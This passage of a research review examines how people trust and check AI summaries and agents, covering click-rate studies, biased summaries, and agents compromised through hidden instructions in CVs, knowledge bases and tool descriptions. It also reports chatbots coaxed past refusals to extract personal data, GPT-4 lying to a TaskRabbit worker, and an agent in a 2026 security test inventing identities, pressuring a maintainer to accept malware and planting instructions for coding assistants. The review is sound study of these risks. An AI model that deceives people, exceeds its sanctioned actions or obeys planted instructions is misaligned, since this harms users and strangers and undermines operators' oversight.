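People also responded to a line stating what share of users had found the answer helpful. They trusted answers with a high figure (65% to 95%) more than answers with a low one (5% to 35%), although Li and Aral had chosen the figures at random.

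People's accounts of their own habits are less reliable than such experiments. For *Says who?*, researchers interviewed eight shoppers about AI summaries of product reviews, and all eight said they would still do more detailed research themselves. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified references from an AI, but 42% said they copied reference entries without checking them. If both figures describe the same group, at least 29% (87 + 42 − 100) gave both answers.

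### How often people open the sources

Browsing data suggest that people rarely click on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults let an app record their browsing throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They also clicked on the ordinary search results about half as often as on pages without a summary.

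This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search, such as full questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), controlling for the type of search and each person's habits. The gap remained, although it was smaller for longer searches. Pew also checked whether each search produced a summary by repeating it in April, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March.

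A field experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US users of the Chrome browser and followed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension hid AI Overviews from 374 of them, chosen at random, and left the page unchanged for 396. The rest used a chatbot version of Google search. When an AI Overview was hidden, the other results moved up to fill the gap, and over 95% of people in the two main groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

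| Measure | With AI summary | Without AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a click on an ordinary result (Pew Research Center) | 8% | 15% |
| Visits that ended the browsing session (Pew Research Center) | 26% | 16% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search (Agarwal and Sen) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to an outside site (Agarwal and Sen) | 72% | 54% |

The last two rows cover only searches for which Google would have shown a summary, so they can be compared directly. The summary reduced clicks by 38%, but over half of these searches ended without a click even when the extension hid the summary. The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. People in both groups were equally satisfied with their searches, so they don't seem to have felt that anything was missing.

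Agarwal and Sen's later account of the experiment, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, puts the reduction at about 39.8%. It also reports that people who clicked through after seeing a summary spent about as long on the website as people who hadn't seen one.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. People often click on a search result to find an answer rather than to check one, and they can check a claim without clicking, by running a second search or relying on what they already know. Still, someone who gets the answer from a summary has less reason to open the source, where they might have noticed a mistake in the summary without looking for one.

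People leave chatbots for outside websites even less often than they leave Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses records of desktop browsing in US households from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside site from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it. Many ChatGPT sessions had no source to check, because people also use it for tasks such as drafting text, and it answers some questions without searching the web.

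*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) observed people using several chatbots that gave references. ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references. Since they hovered more than they clicked, they might check more if they could see the evidence without leaving the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees designs like this, where clicking a citation opens a panel with passages from the cited page.

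The low click rate offers some protection against attacks, because most readers may never click a harmful link in a manipulated summary, although a false security warning may draw more clicks than a footnote. But a manipulated summary can also do harm without a click, through false advice, a phone number or a recommendation. Clicking a link in a suspicious summary is also a poor way to check it, because the attacker may have supplied the link.

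### When the wording changes a decision

An AI summary can differ in tone from its source without stating anything false. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. A language model classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the team counted the pairs that didn't match.

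The team, from the University of California San Diego, then asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, although the university and the paper describe it as 32% more likely.

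That is a large effect, but the team had picked summaries with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the work, the most common change in summaries of product reviews was only from positive to neutral, so a typical summary probably has a much smaller effect. The models were also mostly small, and none was recent.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They took Amazon's AI summaries of reviews for four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and reversed the judgements by hand while keeping the structure, so that "easy to set up", for example, became "hard to set up". The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated it after reading the seller's description, then again after reading the AI summary and after reading four real customer reviews. Wang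 and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to read either the summary or the reviews first for all four products.

The summary moved people's intention to buy by an average of 0.6 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the researchers had slanted it. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, but the order mattered even more. According to the study's statistical model, a summary shown before the reviews moved the rating by about 0.8 points, and one shown afterwards moved it by about 0.4. Roughly half of the individual ratings didn't change after the summary.

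When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews, even if they had read the summary first. Reading the source therefore corrected much of the summary's influence in this experiment. But the experiment required everyone to read the reviews, and people tend to skip the source when a summary comes first. Participants also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even where the summary had influenced them more, so they may not realise when a summary has changed their mind.

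In both experiments, people only said what they would buy. A study of sellers who post fake reviews provides evidence from real sales. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight, because the summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews tend to resemble each other more than real ones do. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, reports that after Amazon introduced AI summaries, sellers who manipulated reviews rose further in its sales ranking than their competitors.

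The study had only indirect evidence of which products had fake reviews, and it can't rule out every other reason for the rise in sales. But it suggests that an attacker can profit from a summary without hiding instructions, because the fake reviews are ordinary text that the model summarises as it should.

### How often summaries are wrong without an attacker

The more often ordinary summaries are wrong, the more a reader gains by checking them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC measured how often AI assistants get news wrong. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

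The full report by the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common were sourcing problems, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster, which affected 31% of answers. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, and the other three assistants each had them in under 25%. According to the security association ASIS, 81% of answers had some problem when minor issues are included. A significant issue isn't always a false statement, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were wrong.

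On questions about the BBC's own news, the share of assistants' answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later one. Invented sources also seem to have become rare in assistants that search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1% to 2% of citations were invented. A reader who opens a citation will therefore usually find a real page, but has to read it to check whether it supports the claim.

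Checking an AI summary against its sources can take a lot of work. For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), researchers put 11,200 questions to ten models with web search and collected nearly 1.3 million pairs of a statement and its cited source, or about 11 per answer. Even with software to fetch the pages, they could evaluate only about 60% of the pairs, partly because some websites blocked the software. The models cited no sources in 7.2% of their answers, so the reader had nothing to open.

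Asking another model to check may not help. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with web search on 100 references, half of them invalid. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The best, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting all the invalid references and 88% of the valid ones. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, but using one to check is still no substitute for reading the source.

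Ordinary errors also make attacks harder to recognise. Suppose that one summary in 10,000 is manipulated to misrepresent its source, and that 31% of the others have a sourcing problem. Only about 1 in 3,100 summaries with a sourcing problem would then be the result of an attack (0.0001 ÷ 0.3101). The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented for the example, but the conclusion holds as long as attacks are much rarer than mistakes. A reader who checks may avoid the harm, but would reasonably assume the AI had made a mistake and have no reason to warn anyone.

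### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Low click rates alone don't prove it, because it makes sense to skip the check when the question is trivial or a mistake would do little harm. The bias is clearer when people follow a machine despite having a reason to doubt it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too much on AI advice even when it conflicted with their own assessment and with expert advice.

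AI search is attractive partly because it is fast. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which it halved the time people needed for a task. When the model was correct, people using AI search were about as accurate as those using ordinary search. People who save time by not comparing sources lose little in that case, but they give up their best chance of noticing when the model is wrong. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted AI answers more also spent less time evaluating them, though this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

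By contrast, people gave lower ratings to text presented as AI output. The information was identical, so those who marked it down were responding to the label rather than its quality. Someone who marks down a correct answer about vaccines for this reason may ignore good advice.

These findings are compatible. Asking people in a survey how credible an answer is makes them think about where it came from. Someone in the middle of a task may not think about the source, and may use an answer they would have rated poorly in a survey.

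Frequent users of AI trusted its answers more than other people did. However, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found a weak correlation between knowing more about AI and being less influenced by a biased model.

How much people trust AI answers in general matters less for protection against attacks than whether they can tell good answers from bad ones. A label that lowers trust in every AI answer makes people doubt correct answers as much as manipulated ones, and adding references raises trust in both.

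### What gets lost when someone forwards a summary

The research here measures people's willingness to share or looks at special cases such as academic references. The best evidence on forwarding would come from studies that follow an AI summary from one person to the next. Li and Aral asked about sharing with a friend, and cite earlier work in which people's stated willingness to share political news matched what they actually shared on Twitter. Sending a summary to a colleague may be different, because the sender's professional reputation is at stake and the recipient may be waiting for it.

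They found that references made people more willing to share an answer, whether or not the references were valid, and that visible uncertainty made them less willing. This suggests that people are most likely to pass on answers that look confident and well sourced, which an attacker can easily imitate.

Forwarding can also remove information. Someone who copies a summary into an email leaves behind the assistant's name, any coloured highlighting and any standard warning that AI can make mistakes. Links may be lost too, depending on the programs involved. The recipient learns of any doubts the sender had about a claim only if the sender writes them down.

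In Li and Aral's experiment, both the AI label and the highlighting lowered trust, so a forwarded copy without them should be more believable than the original. Losing the links should make it less believable, but the name of the colleague who forwarded it may make up for that. These predictions combine separate results, since nobody in the experiment received a forwarded answer.

Academic references can go without a proper check at two steps in a row. In the survey of researchers, 42% copied reference entries without checking them, and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. If the two habits are independent, there is about a one in three chance (0.42 × 0.77) that an author copies entries unchecked and a reviewer then doesn't check them thoroughly. Most papers have several reviewers, which lowers the risk, but each reviewer may assume that someone else has checked.

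The reviewers ICML caught are the clearest real case of people passing on AI text as their own. If the conference had not looked for AI-written reviews, the researchers who submitted the papers would have read the reviews as a human expert's opinion.

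## Can people tell when their own AI agent has been turned against them?

People seldom notice when someone has turned their AI agent against them. In a study of 303 people who worked with compromised agents, participants reported something odd in 8.6% of tasks when their only warning was a disclaimer at the start, and in 25.0% when an alert interrupted them. The study included no tasks with an uncompromised agent, so it can't show how often people would have reported something odd anyway. Noticing doesn't always help. In a smaller study, people often distrusted a manipulated chatbot's advice, but some of them still followed it.

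### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

The 303-person study, from February 2026, tested how often people notice agent-mediated deception, in which a compromised agent misleads its own user. The researchers built nine realistic tasks, each with its own agent and a working attack. They recruited participants online and gave each person three tasks. Most participants (87%) used language models frequently or every day.

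In one task, the participant plays a manager picking the best candidate from several CVs. One CV is a PDF with an invisible layer of text instructing the agent to credit the candidate with strengths such as extensive experience in mathematics, which the job description requires. The agent moves the candidate up its ranking and gives the invented strengths as reasons. The participant reads the recommendation and makes a choice. The participant then reports in a questionnaire whether anything in the agent's output seemed unusual or questionable, and has to describe it if the answer is "yes" or "unsure".

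Participants couldn't see the instruction, but they could have opened the CV and looked for the experience in mathematics. Most of the other tasks also allowed some check of this kind. The attacks changed what the agent read, remembered or did:

| What the attack changed | Example | What the user received |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads (5 tasks) | Instructions hidden in a patient's depression questionnaire | A report with a dangerously high risk score for a patient who isn't severely depressed |
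| What the agent remembers (3 tasks) | A false developer guide in the agent's knowledge base | Advice to install a malicious software package with a familiar-looking name |
| What the agent does (1 task) | An instruction in the description of a ride-booking tool | A price comparison that adds $10 to a competitor's fare |

When the researchers tested the attacks on GPT-4o, the model they used in the study, 98.9% succeeded, so nearly every participant had a successful attack to detect.

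### How often people noticed

The researchers compared three warnings. One group saw a general disclaimer at the start. A second saw an icon and a short reminder next to every answer. For the third, a dialog box appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the task until the participant acknowledged the warning.

The groups reported something odd at rates of 8.6%, 20.0% and 25.0%. Higher rates are better here, unlike click rates in a phishing test. Participants correctly described the attack less often, 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

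Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt sure they could spot problems with an AI system. Confidence made no difference, as those with high confidence noticed something 8.0% of the time and those with low confidence 8.9%.

Only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer remembered seeing it, so it barely served as a warning. Many people who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the attack said they trusted agents more afterwards, and some explained that the warnings had made the system seem safer.

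### What the percentages count

The study presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but its own numbers suggest otherwise. It also gives two different sets of group sizes. The description of the method has three nearly equal groups, while the results table has one large group and two small ones:

| Warning | People (method) | People (results) | Noticed something | Tasks this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
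| Disclaimer at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% | 47 of 549 |
| Reminder with every answer | 103 | 60 | 20.0% | 36 of 180 |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% | 45 of 180 |

The percentages are almost certainly shares of tasks, not people, from groups of 183, 60 and 60. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 183 people with three tasks each make 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The same calculation reproduces every rate in the results table exactly, while the group sizes stated in the method can't produce 20.0% or 25.0%.

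In the study, 85 participants (28%) noticed an attack at some point. The 47 reports in the disclaimer group must have come from at least 16 people (9%) and at most 47 (26%). Users would usually miss a single attack but would have a better chance of noticing at least one if they faced several.

The three groups had 183, 60 and 60 people, a split that random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce. The researchers don't explain it, and they may have tested the warnings at different times or on different kinds of people. The difference between the disclaimer and the alert is much too large to be chance, but some of it could come from who was in each group. The difference between the reminder and the alert is only nine tasks, which could easily be chance.

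The study's biggest gap is that it has no false-alarm rate. Every task contained an attack, so the study didn't measure how people respond to an agent that hasn't been compromised. If people also found something odd in 8% of clean tasks, a rate of 8.6% would mean they could hardly tell the difference. Counting "unsure" as noticing makes this more of a concern, because people can be unsure about an answer for reasons unrelated to an attack. The rates for correct descriptions are more reliable, since a person is unlikely to describe the right attack by accident. These rates suggest that the alert helped, but in three out of four tasks, people who had just seen an alert about suspicious output still said they had noticed nothing unusual.

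The study also measured only what people noticed, not what they decided. It counted every unnoticed attack as successful, but a participant could have suspected nothing and still picked a different candidate.

Participants had no personal stake in the outcome, since they wouldn't have to work with the new employee or pay the higher fare. People may check more carefully when the money or the patient is real. The introductory tutorial also encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks, so that they wouldn't guess the study's purpose. This may have drawn their attention away from signs that the agent had been turned against them.

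### Whether experts do worse

The study reports that experts noticed less than other people and calls this the "Expert's Paradox". It suggests that experts judge the quality of the agent's work and take for granted that the agent produced it honestly. The percentages and group sizes imply these counts:

| Warning | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 tasks (9.6%) |
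| Reminder with every answer | 16 of 87 tasks (18.4%) | 20 of 93 tasks (21.5%) |
| Interrupting alert | 14 of 63 tasks (22.2%) | 31 of 117 tasks (26.5%) |

Across all three groups, IT professionals noticed something in 12.3% of tasks and everyone else in 15.2%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five. That calculation treats each task as independent, but each person did three, so it overstates the evidence for a difference.

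The study also counted everyone who worked in IT as an "expert", even on tasks such as scoring a depression questionnaire, where there is no reason to expect a programmer to do well. In the two programming tasks, where their expertise applied, IT professionals noticed something 0.0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for the others. These rates would fit none and two out of 22 professionals, and three and five out of 37 others. The researchers steered the programming tasks towards people with coding experience, so the others were unlikely to be beginners.

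The result for education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education (p = 0.003). But education was one of ten traits the study tested, and the result is only weak evidence about expertise in a particular task.

An older experiment is also inconclusive. For *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave professional developers a coding assistant that they had trained to suggest insecure code. Each developer's work had four places where the insecure code could get in. With a version that wrote whole pieces of code on request, security experts accepted the insecure code in 11 of 16 places and other developers in 22 of 24. With a version that only completed lines the developer had started, the experts did worse, accepting it in 9 of 16 places while the others accepted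 it in 4 of 24. Only four experts used each version, and many developers unknowingly avoided the bad suggestions by copying code from the web. Neither study shows that experts are worse at noticing attacks, but neither gives an employer much reason to rely on them.

### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

Knowing the subject did seem to help in an October 2025 study of a manipulated chatbot, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, by Lit, Crowder and colleagues. The study had only 15 participants, none of them security professionals. They imagined that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help them secure it. They then used a working copy of Windows to set up a password, a firewall, antivirus software, encryption and a screen lock, in varying order.

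For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice with plausible reasons. For example, it recommended passwords of three or four characters because long ones were supposedly outdated.

Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Lit and colleagues also report that participants used bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 manipulated tasks. These results are hard to reconcile, because the eight who followed all of the advice had two manipulated tasks each, which would account for all 16. Depending on how the researchers counted partial compliance, people followed bad advice in between half and two thirds of the tasks.

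This study did include honest advice for comparison. Participants distrusted the chatbot in 8 of 42 rated tasks when it was honest and in 17 of 28 when it was manipulated. They could evidently tell the difference to some extent, although the researchers judged some borderline cases partly by what the participant had done. Most of the distrust of the honest chatbot concerned the screen lock, on which it had given some questionable advice.

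People were most suspicious when they could follow the reasoning themselves. Five of six distrusted the advice to disable the screen lock, but four of six trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds like extra protection but causes problems. Those who distrusted the antivirus advice mostly already knew something about the subject.

Participants who distrusted the chatbot's advice often followed it anyway. One doubted the firewall instructions but followed them because they had no experience with firewalls. Another complained that the password advice came without good reasons, then made a password from a person's name and a pet's name. Participants couldn't look anything up online, and the instructions for each task were to use the chatbot's advice, so an employee with a search engine might have done better. None of the participants concluded that someone had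 tampered with the chatbot, even when they thought its advice was wrong.

The advice in this study was visible and sometimes absurd, which probably explains why people doubted it much more often than the CV rankings and fare comparisons in the 303-person study.

### Recommendations that serve someone else

A recommendation can be manipulated without being bad advice. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an outside provider, such as a company selling a product, steers a customer's agent. The provider controls only the text about its own product and knows nothing about the customer, but the agent that reads this text also has access to the customer's needs and history.

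The provider's text contains three general instructions for the agent: keep the product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to what the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent then writes a personal sales pitch that the provider could not have written. Every fact in the pitch can be true, and the product can meet the user's basic requirements, so the user has very little to notice.

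The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the agent in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Chose the product, neutral text | Chose the product, provider's instructions | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Six language models simulated all the users, and the researchers say the rates don't estimate how real people would behave. The experiment does show that the agent will make the provider's case, and which parts of that case matter. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, an instruction to favour the product was enough to raise the product's share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the connection to the user's needs raised it to 79.9%.

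The simulated users did check whether a product suited them. In a separate test, they rejected every proposal that got their requirements wrong, however long and detailed it was, and accepted 90.7% of those that correctly matched the product to their needs. But they had no way to see whose interests were behind a product's top ranking.

The steering also continued in longer conversations, where the user could raise objections. Across 25 tasks, such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work, full agreement rose from two tasks (8%) to six (24%). Wang and colleagues found that the agent could adapt its arguments to the user's objections and keep pursuing the same goal.

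The closest evidence from real people is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an experiment with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Participants chose a book they expected to receive, so they had a small personal stake. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". Unlike in the provider study, the researchers gave their instructions directly to the assistant instead of hiding them in a product's text.

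When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, which is close to chance. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, but only 22.3% of those people reported any bias. When they told it to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% reported bias.

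The experiment also gives a rough baseline for suspicion. The published figures imply that about 12% and 10% of people in the two groups without active persuasion reported bias, and they were poor at naming the sponsored books. So 14.6% is only slightly above the baseline. The 8.6% in the 303-person study could also be close to it, although the tasks and questions were very different.

Telling people about the sponsorship had little effect. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each sponsored book, 55.5% of people still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, and the difference could be due to chance. Explaining the manipulation as it happens may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), this reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards an assistant's hidden aim by 78%.

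### Checking whether the job is done

The 303-person study attributes its low rates mainly to people paying attention to whether a delegated task is done, not whether the result is safe. Some participants said they were busy solving the problem, or that they checked the first few results and trusted the rest once those looked right.

The explanation is plausible, but no group in the study did the same tasks without an agent, so we can't tell how much delegation contributed. The study also found that people who trusted the agent less during a task noticed more often, 23% of the time compared with 7%, but they may have lost trust because they had noticed something.

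Other studies partly support this. Developers in the 2023 experiment mostly checked whether the code worked and submitted it once the output looked right. In the security-policy study, people trusted the chatbot more when it gave correct directions through the Windows menus. One participant knew that disabling the screen lock was wrong but still rated the chatbot higher than before, apparently because it had correctly explained where to find the setting.

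People also neglect safety when there is no attacker. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew the researchers would judge the code's security, but only a few explicitly considered security while using Copilot. None wrote fully secure code, with or without Copilot. Delegating to an AI can't fully explain such mistakes if people also make them on their own.

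In another experiment, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how 22 people did on manipulative websites when they worked alone and when they supervised an agent. The websites used tricks such as pre-ticked boxes and extra items slipped into the shopping basket. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight. They could stop a recording at any time. Only the websites were manipulative, not the agent.

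People supervising an agent said they hadn't noticed any manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the option the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Yet people fell for fewer tricks when they were supervising. The study reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows that people did better in ten, equally well in four where nobody had failed, and worse in two. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even though they didn't know exactly what was wrong.

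That strategy works only if the agent's behaviour looks unexpected. Dziemian and colleagues describe an attack from the Gray Swan competition in which the user saw nothing unexpected. The user asked a shopping agent to post a five-star review, but an instruction disguised as a change in the site's policy made it post a one-star review instead. The agent then told the user that the five-star review was online, so the user could have discovered the change only by opening the shop's page and reading the review.

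## Can AI agents get people to act for them or spread their messages?

AI agents can get people to act for them, though most of the good evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to influence people. These chatbots got people to reveal personal information and to choose particular products. The clearest case of an agent manipulating people without being told to comes from a British security test in July 2026. The agent invented identities and pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Some chatbot users also post AI-written prompts that recreate a chatbot's personality in other people's assistants. People disagree about how much of this comes from the AI and how much from its users.

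No outside attacker hijacked the AI in any of these cases. With the OpenClaw skills, by contrast, an attacker planted a setup step and the agent passed it on to its user.

### Chatbots that draw out personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) measured how much personal information people disclosed to chatbots, whereas research on AI persuasion often measures opinions. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available models with four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbots had no special instructions. The direct ones were told to ask for personal information in every exchange. The helpful ones were told to answer the user's request first and then ask. The empathetic ones were also told to offer emotional support, tell short stories about other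 people's experiences and promise confidentiality. The models would have refused a plain order to ask for personal information, but adding a little role-play to the instructions prevented the refusals.

Participants thought the study was about their experience with a chatbot and could talk about anything they liked. Afterwards, the researchers told them the real purpose and let them withdraw their data. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, from hobbies to credit card numbers.

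| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Conversations with signs of discomfort | Users who gave false details (confirmed cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 16 |
| Helpful | About as many as the direct one | 19% | 17 |
| Empathetic | Fewer, but clearly more than the ordinary one | None reported | 4 |

More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three data-collecting chatbots revealed personal information. When the researchers instead used a form to ask for it, offering a more personal conversation in return, only 24% gave any.

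The study calls the empathetic approach the most effective, although the other two collected more personal information. Its advantage was that people hardly noticed it. They trusted the empathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and rarely admitted to giving it false details, but one user of the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." All three chatbots asked for personal information about equally often, so these reactions probably depended on how they asked.

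The researchers compared some of the participants' answers with the profiles they had already given the recruitment website, to check whether they were honest about lying. The researchers could check the answers of 41 people who admitted giving false details, and 40 of them had given false details. The totals for each chatbot include false details, so they can't be used to tell which chatbot collected the most true information.

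The totals also count a hobby the same as a health condition, and the most common details were age, hobbies and country. Participants may have felt safer than usual because they were in a study. The models were small or medium-sized even for their time. The largest one collected the most personal details, although some users complained that it asked too many questions at once.

In Greshake and colleagues' test, a compromised Bing Chat tried to learn its user's name, but a researcher played the user. Zhan and colleagues show that real users will answer such questions. In their experiment, the chatbot's makers instructed it to behave this way, but an attacker who took over an ordinary assistant could aim for the same behaviour.

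In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, a persuasive chatbot also changed which books people chose. Both experiments show that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they think. But the stakes were small, and no one was asked to do anything they would have considered wrong or dangerous.

### An agent that pressed a real person to accept malicious code

The best-known early example of an AI getting a person to act for it is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. The model needed a lot of help, including from a researcher who operated the website for it. The test showed that a model could write a convincing lie to get a person's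 help, but it did not show that a model would seek out people to deceive.

In July 2026, an agent did so during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine Mythos 5 runs were involved.

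| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 is about one in five, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that agents in later runs found and used. Many of the actions affected computer systems rather than people.

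Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, drawing on AISI's technical report, describes the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two developers and a real software project unrelated to the test. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would automatically download the project's next version, so it expected a malicious change to reach the network if the maintainer accepted it.

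The agent couldn't approve changes to the project itself, so it needed a maintainer to do so. It looked up the project's maintainers, collected their email addresses and created accounts under false names. It then submitted a change that contained malicious code but also fixed a bug, which gave the maintainer a good reason to accept it.

Another GitHub user noticed malicious instructions in a related discussion, tested the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer. In response, the agent used a second false identity to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe. It also said the malicious code was an accident, and complained to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026).

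The agent also sent five file transfers under invented names. Two contained malicious files, and the others urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them. The agent also planted instructions for AI coding assistants, so an assistant might have run the malicious code without its user deciding to. In a different run, GitHub suspended an account Mythos 5 was using, and the agent appealed while posing as a human.

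The maintainer eventually concluded that the change contained malware and closed it. The attempt failed because a member of the public was suspicious enough to test the code safely and the maintainer didn't give in to pressure from the invented supporters. AISI found no real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. Since only one maintainer is known to have made a decision, the incident can't show how often such pressure would work.

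Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, points out that maintainers often judge a change by the contributor's history and by what other users say about it. An agent can produce both, and it could also approach many projects at once, including some whose maintainers have little time to check changes.

According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent in this incident relied mainly on deception. In other incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the preceding weeks, agents had reached real computer systems during tests but had not set out to deceive people.

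### How much the test conditions explain

AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the model providers' filters against cyberattacks. It did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering, and nobody was monitoring the runs live with a way to block actions. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the task description also ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agent had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think the error fully explains what happened, because in some runs agents went beyond the task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

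Outside experts drew different conclusions in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute saw an old problem, in which a system reaches its assigned goal in an unintended way. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several companies had used methods their operators had not authorised, even though the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the lack of monitoring.

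These views are compatible. The exercise explains why the agent was trying to break into something, but not why it invented people to put pressure on a stranger, since that wasn't part of its instructions.

### Whether the agent treated the people as real

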